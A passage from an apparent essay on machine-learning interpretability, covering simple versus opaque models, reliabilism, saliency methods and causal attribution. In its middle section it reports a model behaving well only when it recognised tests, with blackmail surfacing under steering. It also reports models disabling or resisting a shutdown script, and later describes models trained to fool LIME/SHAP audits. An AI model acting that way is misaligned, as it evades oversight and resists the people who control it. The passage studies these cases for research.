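Some of Rudin's practical complaints would still apply even if the surrogate were perfect. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries per defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake, compared with 2% for a model with two entries. An accurate explanation of how COMPAS calculated a score does little to help a defendant whose data were entered wrongly. Rudin also observes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that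 many judges may not know this. They could see such an omission in a short list of rules.

### What simple models cost in accuracy

If a simple model predicts as well as the network, the bank has little reason to buy the network and then explain it. Rudin calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, which would include most loan applications. She reports that COMPAS is no more accurate than three rules based on age and past crimes. On a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

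Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a weaker version of her claim. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict trade-off for tabular data. They emphasise generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, so users can plot how an input such as income affects the model's score. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by only a limited margin.

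The interpretable network in *XNNTab* (2025) came close to black-box models and outperformed older interpretable models on nearly every dataset. That is encouraging for new designs, but it also implies that people who used the older models gave up some accuracy.

The simplest models do worse on benchmarks that cover many datasets. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods for tabular data by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. Tuned ensembles of linear models rated 919, while equally well-tuned ensembles of CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, rated 1489. This gap means CatBoost should beat the linear models about 96% of the time. The ratings depend on which methods and datasets are included. In one comparison in *TabAbax* (2026), the gap between the same two methods is only 220 points, or a 78% win rate for CatBoost.

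These figures contradict Rudin less sharply than they seem to. Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much, so a method that is better by a tenth of a point on every dataset would have an excellent rating. Linear models are also the most restricted interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. A bank that wants a simple model should therefore try several. The study did not include black-box models, so its "interpretability tax" refers to longer training times, not lower accuracy.

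*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) estimates how much predictive performance is lost by using an interpretable model. Its system, TICL³, fits one linear model to a whole dataset. For each new case, it finds similar rows and fits a second linear model that corrects the first one's errors on those rows. The prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs. Across 386 evaluations, TICL³ trailed TabICLv2, a strong opaque model, by 1.1 percentage points, and it beat CatBoost in 266. If the gap is in plain accuracy, a bank that used TICL³ instead of TabICLv2 to assess 100,000 applicants would make 1,100 more mistakes, which the benefit of readable decisions may or may not justify.

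But TICL³ is only partly readable. It uses TabICLv2 to choose the similar rows and to supply the targets for both linear models, and Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients don't explain how an input affects either step. An applicant with an income of £28,000 who sees a coefficient of 0.02 per £1,000 can't safely conclude that an income of £34,000 would have added 0.12 to her score, because the system could choose different rows for the higher income and so produce a different coefficient. To find out, someone has to change the income on the form and run the system again, as with a black box.

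For a credit model, Rudin's advice is still a sensible default, and a seller who wants the bank to accept an opaque network should have to show its advantage on the bank's own data. The benchmarks don't cover text, which the most widely used networks now process. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2025, reports some progress on inherently interpretable models but no sign that they will become cheap enough for the most capable systems. People who rely on those systems therefore need another reason to trust them.

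### Trusting a record

One possible ground for trusting a model is a record of good results. Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine has long put tested results ahead of explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. London adds that medicine's causal theories have often turned out to be wrong. A hospital that chose an explainable model over a more accurate one could harm patients, and the explanation might still be wrong.

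Maya Krishnan, in "Against Interpretability" (2020), questions the demand for interpretable models. People who make it usually want something further, such as assurance that a model's outputs are justified or that it doesn't discriminate, and they may be able to get this by other means. A regulator who suspects discrimination can compare a model's decisions across racial groups without knowing how it made them.

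Juan Durán and Nico Formanek supplied a theory for this attitude in 2018, computational reliabilism, which they originally developed for computer simulations. It holds that a person may justifiably believe the output of an opaque process if the process is reliable. The evidence for reliability comes from four sources: formal checks and comparison with real data, tests of whether results hold when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

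Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts certify a system by checking its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making any claim about its internals. They reserve "trust" for a psychological state and call dependence on consistent performance "reliance", which by their definition requires no understanding. A record of good performance can still meet Jacovi and colleagues' standard for warranted trust, because if somebody secretly made the model worse, its results would eventually get worse too, and users' confidence should fall with them.

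But the comparison with drugs overstates the evidence for opaque networks. A randomised trial shows that a drug causes patients to improve, even if nobody knows how. A network's test accuracy shows how often its outputs match known answers, which is not evidence that using the network makes anybody better off. The closest equivalent to a drug trial would randomly assign some doctors to use the network and others to work without it. That would also be causal inference, with the network as the treatment, and nobody would need to know how the network works.

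Defenders of causal explanation mainly object that a model's track record covers only conditions like those in which it was compiled. In another version of the loan example, applicants with a clean repayment history always repay, others never do, and the bank's network approves everyone who owns a home. In the first town, repayment history and home ownership match in 95% of cases, and 9,500 of 10,000 borrowers repay. This gives a precise estimate of the repayment rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 94.6% to 95.4%. Then the bank opens a branch in a town where the two match in only 60% of cases, and 40% of its borrowers there default.

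A bank that knew the network responds only to home ownership could have predicted this. Half the applicants in each town have a clean record and half own a home, so the repayment rate among approved applicants equals the share of applicants for whom the two inputs agree:

P(repays | approved) = P(A = 1 | B = 1) = p

The bank can calculate p from the application forms before it makes any loans. It needs one fact about the network and one about the town. It must also assume that applicants with clean records still repay their loans there, which no study of the network could establish.

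A reliabilist would answer that the bank should have noticed that the new applicants were different and stopped relying on the old record. But new applicants always differ in some way, and a bank that doesn't know what the network responds to can't tell which differences matter. The same move would have been harmless for a network that responds only to the repayment record. The bank could instead test the network on a few hundred borrowers in the new town, which would easily reveal a fall from 95% to 60%. This works well where outcomes arrive quickly, but loans can take years to default.

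Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, make the same objection in general terms. They say it is unclear how to judge when test evidence is sufficient, and sufficiently diverse, to trust a model. They mention "clever Hans" predictions, which are correct for reasons unrelated to the task and so fail when circumstances change. Yet they are nearly as sceptical about current explanations, because there is usually no correct answer to check them against. They would require a method to explain related cases consistently, and then several methods to agree. Agreement isn't enough by itself, since the methods can all give the same wrong explanation.

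Causal theory does offer results on transportability, which state the conditions under which a causal effect measured in one population carries over to another. Joshi and colleagues think these results could explain the failed knowledge edits they cite, but they leave open whether anyone could use the conditions to predict which prompts an edit will work on before making it. The loan example took one line to answer because somebody had already established what the network responds to. If that person was wrong, London's point about medicine applies, because a bank with a false causal theory could be more confident in the new town than a bank with none.

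### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

The Google DeepMind team came to a similar view after years of studying the insides of networks. It first aimed to reverse-engineer them completely, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why this is no longer the team's main goal. One obstacle it names is self-repair. When a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts compensate, so causal interventions don't give clean information.

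Under the new programme, researchers start from a real goal, such as preventing a model from behaving differently during tests. They then choose a proxy task, which is a measurable stand-in for that goal on current models. They try the simplest methods first, including rewording the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning, and invent new ones only when those fail. The team would judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by whether it helps with such tasks.

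Its leading example is Anthropic's testing of its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. In the usual tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend, the rate had dropped to 0%. But the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal numerical values on two contrasting prompts to get a steering vector, a list of numbers that here represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector from the model's internal values, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They understood the model only very incompletely, but well enough to correct the flaw in the test.

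The programme also gave the team a reason to abandon an unsuccessful line of work. For much of 2024, the team had worked on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal values as combinations of a few features that people may be able to name. The team expected classifiers built on these features to work better on new kinds of data. They mostly didn't, so the team shifted its effort to other work. Measures of how accurately the features reproduced the network's values had kept improving, so they hadn't revealed the problem.

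Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy need not carry over to the real goal. They think the sparse autoencoders failed because the training data did not determine which features should carry over to new data, and that the researchers could have foreseen this with a theory of identification. They may be right, but the researchers found the problem by testing, before the theory was used to explain it.

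The Sonnet example supports the causal side better. The 8% figure is evidence of hidden misbehaviour only if subtracting the vector removed the model's awareness of the test and nothing else. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case the researchers would have caused the behaviour they thought they had uncovered. The team doesn't believe this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. It also reports that a number of other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning the test but, unlike the chosen vector, did not lead it to blackmail anyone. The vectors did equally well on this measure but supported different conclusions about how the model would behave outside a test. To choose between them, researchers have to ask what each one changes, which is a causal question.

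In a second case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read the model's reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Changing the prompt was a causal experiment that required no access to the model's internals. But Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

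The DeepMind team warns that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy will fit its quirks, and imagines a lie detector that scores perfectly because it catches only models that write "I should lie now". It advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the real goal and to test on different data. It also accepts correctly predicting the effect of an intervention as a proxy task, which is close to what Joshi and colleagues want. The remaining difference is that, before a method fails, Joshi and colleagues would state and check the assumptions its success depends on, while the DeepMind team would run more tests.

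### Where the four positions part

Once each side has made its concessions, they still disagree about four claims:

1. *A simple model can do the job about as well as an opaque one.* Rudin said in 2018 that she had yet to meet a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. Defenders of the other positions can agree with her about loans and still need grounds for trusting systems that work with text.
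2. *An explanation that is sometimes wrong can justify relying on a model.* Rudin denies this for high-stakes decisions. A defender of causal surrogates accepts it if someone has bounded the error for the case at hand, and a pragmatist accepts it if the explanation helps with the task. For a reliabilist, the model's record has to provide the justification anyway.
3. *Good results are enough, even if nobody knows how the model produces them.* Reliabilists accept this wherever the tests resemble the conditions of use. Defenders of causal explanation can agree with them that far. Rudin would not, because a flaw in an opaque model is hard to find and a judge can't adjust its output for facts it leaves out.
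4. *Knowing what a network responds to predicts failures that equally expensive testing would miss.* The case for causal explanation depends on this claim, and reliabilists and pragmatists have reason to doubt it.

An experiment could settle the last of these for a given network. Two teams would get the network and equal budgets. One would test it under conditions as varied as it could devise, and the other would study what the network responds to. Both would then record predictions of the network's accuracy in several new settings before anyone ran it there. For the loan network, the second team would easily make the better predictions, since it needs only one fact about the network and a count of the application forms. For a network with a billion parameters, it might use up its budget without finding one such fact.

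## What saliency maps measure and where they fail

A saliency map marks the pixels scored as relevant to a network's output, which is a less demanding way to look for what the network responds to. Narendra and colleagues dismissed such maps as correlational and built a causal model instead. Whether that was fair depends on the saliency method, because the popular ones measure different things.

### Four methods and a two-pixel image

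In a simple example, an image has two pixels with brightness x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 10 (white). The network outputs the brightness of the brighter pixel, so f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) = 6. Many image classifiers contain steps that take a maximum like this.

A plain gradient map scores each pixel by the slope of the output:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

One backward pass through the network, the procedure that computes slopes during training, scores all pixels at once. Pixel 1 scores 1 because brightening it slightly raises the output by the same amount, and pixel 2 scores 0.

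*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that uses the filter responses in the last convolution layer. For each filter k, it averages the slope of the output over all Z positions in the response Aᵏ. It then multiplies the response by that average, adds up the filters and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢ

φᵢ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢ)

The result is a coarse map, which software enlarges to the size of the image. Suppose the two-pixel network has a single filter that copies the image. The average slope is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so the pixels score 3 and 1. Pixel 2 gets a positive score because the averaging gives it half of pixel 1's slope.

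Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) presented in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages each pixel's slope along the way, and multiplies it by the change in the pixel:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

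When the path starts from a black image, pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 2 throughout, so the average slope is 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2, and their scores are 6 and 0.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which average what each pixel adds over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, S runs over the sets that leave out feature i, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. SHAP usually averages v over many baseline examples, but this example uses one black image as the baseline to keep the arithmetic short. Pixel 1 adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 5. Pixel 2 adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 1.

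| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 6 | 0 |
| SHAP, black baseline | 5 | 1 |
| Fall in output if someone blacks out the pixel | 4 | 0 |

The scores from Integrated Gradients and from SHAP each add up to 6, the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, doesn't determine how to divide the 6 between the pixels.

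### Are these methods "only correlational"?

To estimate a gradient, we can intervene on the network's input. We raise one pixel by a small amount h, leave the others alone, rerun the network, and divide the change in the output by h. The gradient is the limit of this ratio as h approaches zero. It depends only on the image and the weights, so none of the calculations above used a dataset. A correlation would change if the photographs changed, just as the gap in approvals between home owners and other applicants changed from town to town.

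Sarpong and Commey (2026) repeat the charge in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, where they write that all gradient-based methods compute "associational quantities" relative to a reference distribution. A plain gradient has no reference distribution, and they later explain that they mean association in a loose sense that includes sensitivity. They are right that the scores are not causal effects in the world. A network's sensitivity to a pixel in an X-ray does not show what causes the disease. But the complaint in the IBM paper was about what the scores reveal about the network.

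SHAP brings in correlations between features only if it fills in missing features with the values that usually accompany the known ones.

The IBM team complained that saliency maps don't show the effect of masking. This is true of gradient maps but not of occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus had introduced for convolutional networks several years earlier. Occlusion slides a patch across the image, reruns the network at each position and records how far the output falls. Covering part of the image is an intervention, so the resulting saliency map can help answer causal questions.

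A stronger objection to gradient maps is that the effect of a small change in an input is a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Sarpong and Commey give the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Its slope there is 0.034, so linear extrapolation gives a drop of 0.034 in the output when x is set to 0, but the actual drop is 0.993. Because the function has levelled off by x = 1, a gradient map would show an essential feature as almost irrelevant. Integrated Gradients gives 0.993 because it averages the slope from x = 0 to x = 1.

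That fix makes the score depend on the baseline. If the baseline for the two-pixel image is white instead of black, Integrated Gradients gives −4 and 0, and SHAP gives −2 and −2. Pixel 1 raises the output compared with black and lowers it compared with white. Both statements are true, but a reader who sees only a coloured map can't tell which comparison it shows. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which two common baselines, zero and the average input, can give opposite signs for most features.

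The scores also don't answer the question people are likely to ask. Blacking out pixel 1 lowers the output by 4, but none of the four methods gives that number. SHAP's score of 5 averages the effects of adding pixel 1 to a black image and to an image that already contains pixel 2, and the user wanted only the second effect. A score of 0 also doesn't mean that a pixel has no influence. Brightening pixel 2 from 2 to 9 raises the output by 3, although its gradient and Integrated Gradients scores are both 0. Each method computes a definite quantity, but often nobody has shown that it is the one that would answer the user's question, which Joshi and colleagues call the estimand.

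### Randomised weights and shifted inputs

A map can also look convincing without depending on the network. An edge detector outlines the dog in a photograph whatever the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the new map with the old. They randomised the weights all at once, layer by layer until all were random, or in one layer only. Their example is the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂), so different weights give a different map. If a method's map stays the same when the weights change, the method can't help anyone debug the model.

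A second test compares the original network's maps with those of a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were independent of both the weights and the training data. Guided backpropagation suppresses slopes of one sign in the backward pass, so the result is no longer the gradient of the network's function. Guided Grad-CAM combines this method with Grad-CAM. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the evidence lists plain gradients and Integrated Gradients as passing both tests, and the results for Grad-CAM and its variants as mixed.

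These results may depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the first test on images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to classify the digit, another was trained to classify the shape, and a third had random weights. The maps for the trained networks highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps for the random network. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test. In an ordinary photograph, a single object often fills most of the frame, so an accurate map may look similar to an outline of the edges.

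Passing the weight-randomisation test shows only that a method's saliency maps depend in some way on the model's weights, which is weak evidence that the maps are correct. A method that computed the gradient and then swapped the brightest pixels with the darkest would pass, even though its maps would be exactly wrong. Researchers still read too much into the result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights of its image classifier changed the saliency maps a great deal, and infers from this that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees.

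Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested for the opposite fault, where a map changes but the model's behaviour does not. When they added a constant to the input data without changing the model's predictions, many methods gave misleading scores. They proposed that a reliable method should satisfy input invariance, meaning that its scores are as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is.

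A network with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose the network outputs 2x, so an input of 3 gives 6. The analyst then adds 1 to every input and changes the network to 2x − 2, so the input becomes 4 and the output is still 6. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 6 before the change and 8 after it. If the analyst also moves the baseline from 0 to 1, the score returns to 6. So in this example the method is correct, but the analyst accidentally changed the comparison by leaving the baseline at 0. This is a practical hazard because software often uses zero as the default baseline, whatever zero means in the data.

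### Why a score can be compatible with any behaviour

Integrated Gradients and SHAP owe much of their reputation to axioms, properties that a good attribution should supposedly have. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that axioms rule out errors caused by the attribution method itself. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claim that only Integrated Gradients satisfies the original axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. But this uniqueness is useful only if the properties help with the user's question.

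Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that two popular properties, completeness and linearity, do not guarantee that an attribution method reveals how a model behaves. Linearity, as they define it, means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

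Three credit models that use only income illustrate the core of the proof. The baseline income is zero, and the applicant earns £30,000.

| How the model scores income | Credit score at £30,000 | Attribution to income | Effect of another £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points per £1,000 | 60 | 60 | +2 |
| 3 points per £1,000 up to £20,000, then flat | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 points per £1,000 up to £24,000, then minus 2 per £1,000 | 60 | 60 | −2 |

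Income is the only feature and the score at zero income is 0, so completeness requires the attribution to be 60 in each row. The applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help her. An attribution of 60 is compatible with a higher income raising her score, leaving it unchanged or lowering it. The plain gradient gives the right answer in all three rows.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model has both. A user who has only the attribution therefore can't be sure of distinguishing two kinds of behaviour better than by guessing. Formally, for any rule that turns attributions into verdicts,

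specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct alarms and specificity the guaranteed rate of correct all-clears. Someone who ignores the model and raises the alarm at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which is already as good as the theorem allows.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also assumes that the set of models under consideration is rich enough to include functions that behave as specified in that neighbourhood and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition. A user who knew that the model was linear could infer its behaviour from any of the usual methods.

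The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including contrived ones, but training may produce better-behaved functions. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection with a result about averages. For simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution and the baselines are suitable, a complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

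They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For 20 test examples per network, they used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether changing it would make the output vary more than in 80% of comparison cases. They checked these predictions by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

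The image result is less damaging than it sounds because each feature was a single pixel, and people read saliency maps by region. The tabular results are harder to dismiss, since an applicant may well ask about a single feature, such as whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Their theorem shows that the values alone couldn't support that conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

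Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding on the question first and then running the model until it is answered. In their experiments, 20 runs were enough to find out whether raising a feature would raise the output. A method with a worst-case guarantee can take far more. Finding out whether any combination of 5% changes to ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, takes roughly 20,000 runs, even assuming that the output never changes faster than the input. The number grows exponentially with the number of features. But SHAP doesn't always need fewer runs. For tabular data, they used 100 baseline examples and 500 subsets of features, or 50,000 runs per case if they combined each subset with each example.

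### Choosing what to put in place of a pixel

Rerunning a model on a partly masked image still leaves the problem of choosing a baseline, the values that replace the masked pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) examines how this choice affects the Deletion metric, a common way to rank attribution methods. The metric replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and gives a method a better score if the model's output drops quickly. In tests of more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, the ranking changed with the replacement values, for instance when noise or shuffled pixels were used instead of zeros.

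Even in a linear model, the ranking of saliency methods provably depends on how the test changes the pixels. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its brightness, so methods that multiply the two, such as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, come out best. Adding random noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, regardless of brightness, so plain gradients come out best. A researcher could therefore make a favourite method look good by choosing the change that suits it.

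Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information without producing an image unlike anything the network saw in training. None of the existing replacements they tested did both. With most of them, the network confidently named a class even when the replacement filled the whole image. The related Insertion metric starts from an image made entirely of the replacement and adds the high-scoring pixels back. It gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from highly unnatural images. Picard and colleagues propose an artificial image designed to activate none of the features in the network's second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off, but the image must be made separately for each network.

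Sarpong and Commey's response is a checklist of ten things that a study using attributions should report:

- the model and the exact output under study;
- what counts as a feature, and any processing of the map before display;
- the baseline;
- what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the path or the sampling scheme;
- the axioms that the method satisfies;
- the number of samples and the resulting uncertainty;
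- the results of a randomisation test;
- a measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
- the known failures that apply.

They also argue that two methods disagree about a model only if they make the same choices on such points, because otherwise they have answered different questions. In a study they cite, explanations of the same prediction by different methods had a median rank correlation below 0.5, but this may reflect different questions rather than disagreement. Following the checklist would make it much easier to tell what a map shows. But no item requires researchers to state which decision or what-if question the map is meant to help with, although Bilodeau and colleagues consider this crucial.

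### What the maps are good for

The best argument for saliency maps is that they are quick and can suggest where to look. A gradient map takes one backward pass, and Integrated Gradients typically takes 20 to 300 steps. Exact Shapley values for only 20 features require about a million evaluations, so SHAP usually relies on sampling. Suppose a hospital's network for reading X-rays has learned to recognise a watermark that one clinic adds to its images. If a map highlights the watermark, the hospital has a reason to erase it and rerun the network, which shows whether the watermark affected that prediction. The hospital doesn't have to think of watermarks in advance. A map that doesn't highlight the watermark is much less informative, because the output may have levelled off or another feature may be masking the watermark's influence.

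There is also some evidence that maps can improve people's judgement. *Grad-CAM: Why did you say that?* (2016), a shorter paper on the same method, reports user studies in which untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by their visual explanations, even when both made identical predictions. This is close to what Jacovi and colleagues require of warranted trust, because the users' confidence followed a real difference in ability that wasn't visible in the predictions. But the studies used Guided Grad-CAM, one of the two methods that failed the randomisation tests, although users may have picked up a genuine signal from its Grad-CAM half. The result also doesn't show that users could predict where either network would fail.

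These benefits assume that nobody has tampered with the model. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can discriminate on real data even when its LIME and SHAP explanations show no sign of it. Both methods query the model with artificial combinations of inputs, and a dishonest developer can train it to behave differently on those. A bank checking a supplier's credit model for discrimination would learn more from the model's decisions on real applications than from a SHAP chart, even if the bank computed the chart itself.

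## Measuring the causal effect of an input or a concept

Saliency scores often mislead because there is no agreed definition of what they measure. In causal methods, the analyst first specifies a change to an input, and the score is the resulting change in the output. The analyst must also decide what happens to the other inputs when that one changes, and this decision can turn a positive score into a negative one.

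### The average causal effect of an input

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, define the average causal effect (ACE) of setting an input xᵢ to the value a as

ACE(xᵢ = a) = E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] − baseline

The first term is the network's average output when the analyst sets one input to the value *a* in every case and leaves the other inputs unchanged. The baseline is the average of that term over the input's whole range, with every value equally likely.

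Suppose a credit model gives 2 points per £1,000 of income and 10 points for owning a home. Half the applicants own one, and incomes run from zero to £100,000. Setting every income to £30,000 gives an average score of 65. The baseline, which averages the score over incomes spread evenly across the range, is 105, so the average causal effect (ACE) is −40. If the analyst extends the range to include an applicant who earns £1 million, the baseline rises to 1,005 and the ACE becomes −940, although the model is the same. Chattopadhyay and colleagues intend the uniform range for cases where nobody has better information, and they also allow a baseline chosen from domain knowledge. Comparing two values of the same input is safer, because the baseline cancels. Raising everyone's income from £30,000 to £31,000 adds 2 points whichever range the analyst uses.

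Plotting the ACE against a gives a curve for each input. For a network that identifies species of iris from flower measurements, the curves showed that small petals favour one species, medium petals another and large petals a third. Apart from the baseline, this curve is the partial dependence plot that the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, so the causal framing adds an interpretation more than a new quantity. Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *A Causality Inspired Framework for Model Interpretation*, likewise find that the scores of some established explanation methods align with the average treatment effect, the usual name for a difference between two interventional averages.

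The direct way to compute the first term is to overwrite the field in every row of the data and rerun the network, which is slow for images with hundreds of pixels. Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate it with a second-order Taylor expansion:

E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) · Σ)

Here μ is the average case with input i set to a, and Σ contains the covariances of the other inputs. The analyst runs the network once on this case and adds a correction for the function's curvature. A further shortcut for computing the correction cut the time per calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Polynomials fitted to the results, called causal regressors, then supply the values in between.

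The expansion assumes a smooth network, but many networks, including the one for irises, contain units of the form max(0, ·). The small loan network with hidden units C and D shows how the approximation can then fail. Let B now be the share of her home that an applicant owns, from 0 to 1. The output still equals A, her repayment record, so the true average is 0.5 for every value of B and the ACE is zero. The shortcut runs the network on an applicant with the average record, A = 0.5, and the output is then |B − 0.5|. The curvature is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the correction doesn't help. The approximate curve is a V with an average height of 0.25, so the shortcut gives both full ownership and no ownership an ACE of +0.25, even though B has no effect on the output.

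Chattopadhyay and colleagues also assume that the inputs don't cause one another, though a hidden factor may affect several of them. They consider this reasonable for images, since someone can paint over one patch without changing its neighbours. The assumption fails for networks that feed their own output back in as a later input, so for those they rerun each sequence to capture the resulting changes to later inputs. It holds for a loan form, because typing a number in one box does not alter the others. But it fails if someone reads the score as the effect of a real rise in income, which might also change the applicant's savings or address.

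### What an average leaves out

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the function *y = ab*, with a baseline of 2 for each input, to show the advantage of ACE over Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients scores *a* at about 3.5 when the inputs are 3 and 5, and at about 51 when they are 3 and 100. They call this misleading because *a* is 3 both times. ACE averages over *b*, so its score for *a* is the same in both cases. But lowering *a* from 3 to 2 reduces the output by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second, so a person who asks about her own case wants a score that varies with *b*.

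Averaging can even hide an effect completely. In the network that approves a loan exactly when A and B differ, both inputs have an ACE of zero.

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) presents a method that explains a network's decision on a given input without using averages. A network built from max(0, ·) units divides the possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each. The method lists the inequalities that define the input's region and the network's decision, then deletes the redundant ones. Because it works directly on the network and not on a surrogate model, every statement it produces is true of the network.

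If an output above 0.5 means approval, the loan network approves an applicant who has a clean record and owns her home outright. The explanation for her approval lists two conditions, A + B > 1.5 and B ≥ A. It is correct, because every applicant who satisfies both gets a loan. But it also suggests that owning a home helped, although the network approves applicants with clean records whether or not they own one. The condition B ≥ A marks the edge of a region, and the network makes the same decision on the other side.

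### Postcode, income and the value of a missing field

SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time, so it needs a rule for handling those it hasn't yet revealed. When inputs are correlated, the choice of rule affects the attributions.

Suppose half of a bank's applicants live in a district called P, where the average income is £24,000, and half live elsewhere, where it is £36,000. The network gives 2 points per £1,000 of income and ignores the postcode, so the average score is 60. An applicant from P earns £28,000 and scores 56. SHAP has to divide the difference of −4 between her postcode and her income:

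φ(postcode) = ½[v(P) − 60] + ½[56 − 56]

φ(income) = ½[56 − 60] + ½[56 − v(P)]

The only unsettled quantity is v(P), the expected score when the postcode is known and the income is not. It is 60 if the analyst draws the missing income from all applicants and 48 if she draws it from residents of P.

| Rule for the missing income | Postcode | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal: draw from all applicants | 0 | −4 |
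| Conditional: draw from residents of P | −6 | +2 |
| Causal, if postcode affects income | −6 | +2 |
| Causal, if income affects postcode or a third factor affects both | 0 | −4 |
| Causal, if postcode affects income and SHAP always reveals it first | −12 | +8 |

The applicant's income of £28,000 counts against her in some rows and in her favour in others. Both are accurate, because her income is below the average for all applicants but above the average for her district.

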